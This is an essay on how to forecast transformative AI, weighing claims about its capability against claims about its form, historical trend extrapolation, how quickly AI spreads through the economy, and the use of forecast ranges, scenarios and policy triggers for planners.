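Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will be able to run a drug trial from design to final report without human help. If this happens, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the system will be a larger version of today's language models. The chance that both parts come true is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the first part alone.

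| Outcome in 2040 | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI can run drug trials, and the system is an enlarged language model | 24% |
| AI can run drug trials, but the system is something else | 36% |
| AI cannot run drug trials | 40% |

The full claim has a 76 per cent chance of being wrong, but in nearly half of those cases (36 / 76) AI will still be able to run drug trials. If she publishes only the full claim, a reader who dismisses it because it sounds too specific would be unprepared for those cases.

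A forecast that leaves out a technology's form and states its function loosely is almost impossible to get wrong. Muehlhauser avoids this by suggesting a numerical definition of human-level AI, as a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations on the official American list. The machine may need up to six months of training and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

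He would change the numbers to suit the purpose. Someone interested in employment could ask about 70 per cent of occupations, at the same cost as a human worker. Someone who fears losing control of AI could ask about a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of the best tenth of workers, whatever the cost.

The best reply to Muehlhauser is that people who prepare for AI often can't ignore its form. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks are betting that future systems will be neural networks. A law may identify dangerous systems by how much computing power went into training them, because officials can observe that more easily than ability. Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds crude, since the same amount of computing can produce systems of very different ability and developers can arrange to stay just below the limit.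 If someone finds a way to build equally capable AI with much less computing power, the law will fail to identify dangerous systems built that way.

On the drug-trial figures, a safety method that works on any system has a 60 per cent chance of being relevant by 2040, and one that works only on language models has a 24 per cent chance. The specialised method would have to be 2.5 times as valuable, if relevant, to be an equally good investment. It may well be, because a method that works on every possible system might not exist. Researchers often have to bet on a particular form of AI, but they can estimate the probability of that form separately from the probability that the capability arrives.

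Policymakers can use a system's function to decide when to act and its form to decide how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that calls for stricter safety measures when a system gains particular dangerous abilities, whatever its design. The choice of measures will still depend on how the system works.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He treated the rate at which coal output doubled as a law of accelerating progress and extended that law to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) presents him as an early example of reasoning now common in AI. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology eventually levels off but argues that a faster one always replaces it, so overall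 progress stays exponential.

Fisher and Severini, who are political scientists, argue that people who disagree about transformative AI disagree mainly about history and philosophy, not about computers. In their account, anyone who believes that human-level AI is on the horizon has to defend three assumptions:

- that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it;
- that history follows patterns stable enough to project over the long term;
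- that technology will go on improving exponentially.

Anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable has to be certain of all three. Fisher and Severini consider the burden of proof for such forecasts very heavy, though they don't claim that such forecasts are impossible.

Predicting the end of a trend can be as risky as predicting its continuation. Theodore Modis, a longstanding critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth follows S-shaped curves. In 2005 he fitted one to the number of internet users and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. He presented the figure as a rough illustration, but the share in the United States is now about 92 per cent.

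Economists have better evidence for a slowdown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite, estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more and more effort. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts.

Fisher and Severini's argument works well against claims of inevitability but less well against probability estimates. If someone gives each of the three assumptions an 80 per cent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, which is far from certain but much too high to ignore.

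Exponential progress also probably isn't necessary. Human-level AI is a fixed target, so steady progress would reach it too, only later. Anyone who confidently expects no transformation before 2060 is also making a long-range forecast and has to defend its assumptions. If the distant future is as uncertain as Fisher and Severini believe, nobody can confidently rule out transformative AI either.

They also warn that, whoever is right, companies and governments that believe human-level AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, and that their efforts make it more likely. A forecast of AI can attract the money that helps it come true, whereas oil geologists' forecasts could not change how much oil was in the ground.

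### People who expected rapid progress

Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that some people did foresee developments in AI years in advance. In 2015, as a journalist, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them were talking about the dangers of AI. He worried in an article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract them from poverty and animal welfare. He now considers this a serious mistake.

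He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would have issued joint warnings and insurers would have been preparing for a shock. In 2023, many leading AI researchers did sign a joint statement warning of the risk of extinction.

Matthews also cites forecasts for specific years. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came out of the same circles, made predictions for AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate, except that their forecasts of company revenue were much too low. Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay predicted very fast progress, projected that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote in April 2026, it was on course for $650–700 billion.

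This is good evidence that people who expected rapid progress were not fools, but it has gaps. Matthews names three people he remembers meeting in 2015, all of whom became prominent in AI. He doesn't list everyone at the conference and what each of them expected, so we can't calculate a hit rate. He says they shared an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important, but openness can't be wrong in the way a dated forecast can. He also has an interest in the subject, because he now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which funds work on the risks of AI.

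The dated forecasts are mostly about quantities one or two years ahead, such as investment. Someone can be excellent at these and still be wrong about what AI will do to society by 2045. Matthews seems to agree. He concedes that the Extropians, a group of futurists, have a poor record. He also remains extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, though he no longer dismisses them.

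The people he met in 2015 were right without knowing what form AI would take. Researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind current language models. Their success is therefore better evidence for Muehlhauser's advice than for trusting detailed pictures of the future.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that rapid progress in AI will transform society quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect large effects, but over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to reorganise their work around an invention.

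Electricity is the standard example. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Sarma and colleagues also give reasons why AI might spread faster. Software reaches customers almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI could also help people put it to use. But the ChatGPT figure counts people who tried a product, which is closer to installing a single large motor than to rebuilding the factory. The main question is whether AI can speed up the rebuilding, and there is little evidence on that yet.

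Suppose AI that can do most intellectual work appears in 2030. If its effects take as long to show up in productivity figures as electricity's did, they will appear between 2050 and 2070. If they take a quarter as long, they will appear between 2035 and 2040. A forecaster who predicted the AI's arrival exactly could therefore still be wrong by decades about when the transformation happens.

Matthews's examples are about what AI companies would build, earn and spend, so they do little to refute Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which is about how quickly everyone else will change.

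### Ranges, scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts of human-level AI to prepare for several possible futures, and stop trying to settle on one date. Military planners already prepare this way for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues note that their review is not systematic and that language models drafted most of the text, which people then checked and revised, but their advice is still worth judging on its reasoning.

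The best protection against errors of quantity is to forecast a range. A forecaster can give a range of years that she thinks is 80 per cent likely to include the arrival of transformative AI, instead of a single year such as 2035. Most people make such ranges too narrow, so she should check hers against past errors, as Farmer and Lafond did with their cost forecasts. An organisation that would do the same thing at both ends of the range doesn't need a better forecast.

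A range doesn't protect anyone from an error of kind. A wider range of dates would not have helped hospitals that took Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, because he had misjudged the demand for them. Scenarios deal with this better, as long as they differ in more than speed. In 2016 a hospital could have written down three:

- Software reads the scans, and the hospital needs fewer radiologists.
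- Software makes scans faster, doctors order more of them, and the hospital needs more radiologists.
- Software reads scans well, but the law still requires a doctor to sign each report, and staffing hardly changes.

Stopping the training of radiologists makes sense only in the first scenario, so the hospital could have seen that the advice was risky without knowing which scenario was most likely.

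Scenarios have weaknesses too. Forecasters can't score them the way they score probabilities, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than a plain one even though every added detail makes it less likely. Writing separate questions about function, form and effect, each with its own probability and resolution criteria, can reduce both problems.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional. Telling an official that an event has a 20 per cent chance is of little use unless she also learns how her actions would change that chance. A government deciding whether to fund safety research, for example, needs a forecast for each choice.

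Since no list of scenarios is complete, they recommend choosing in advance which events should make planners reconsider. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers need careful wording, because people could argue for years about what "substantially" means. To know when a trigger has been met, governments would need frequent tests by organisations independent of the AI companies, and reports from the companies on how much of their own research AI is doing.

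How soon officials should act depends on what they are responsible for. Those responsible for jobs and education can wait for changes in hiring and wages, which usually leave some time to respond. But a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it, so security officials have to act on evidence of what AI can do, even though past forecasters have often misjudged what would follow from a technology's capabilities.
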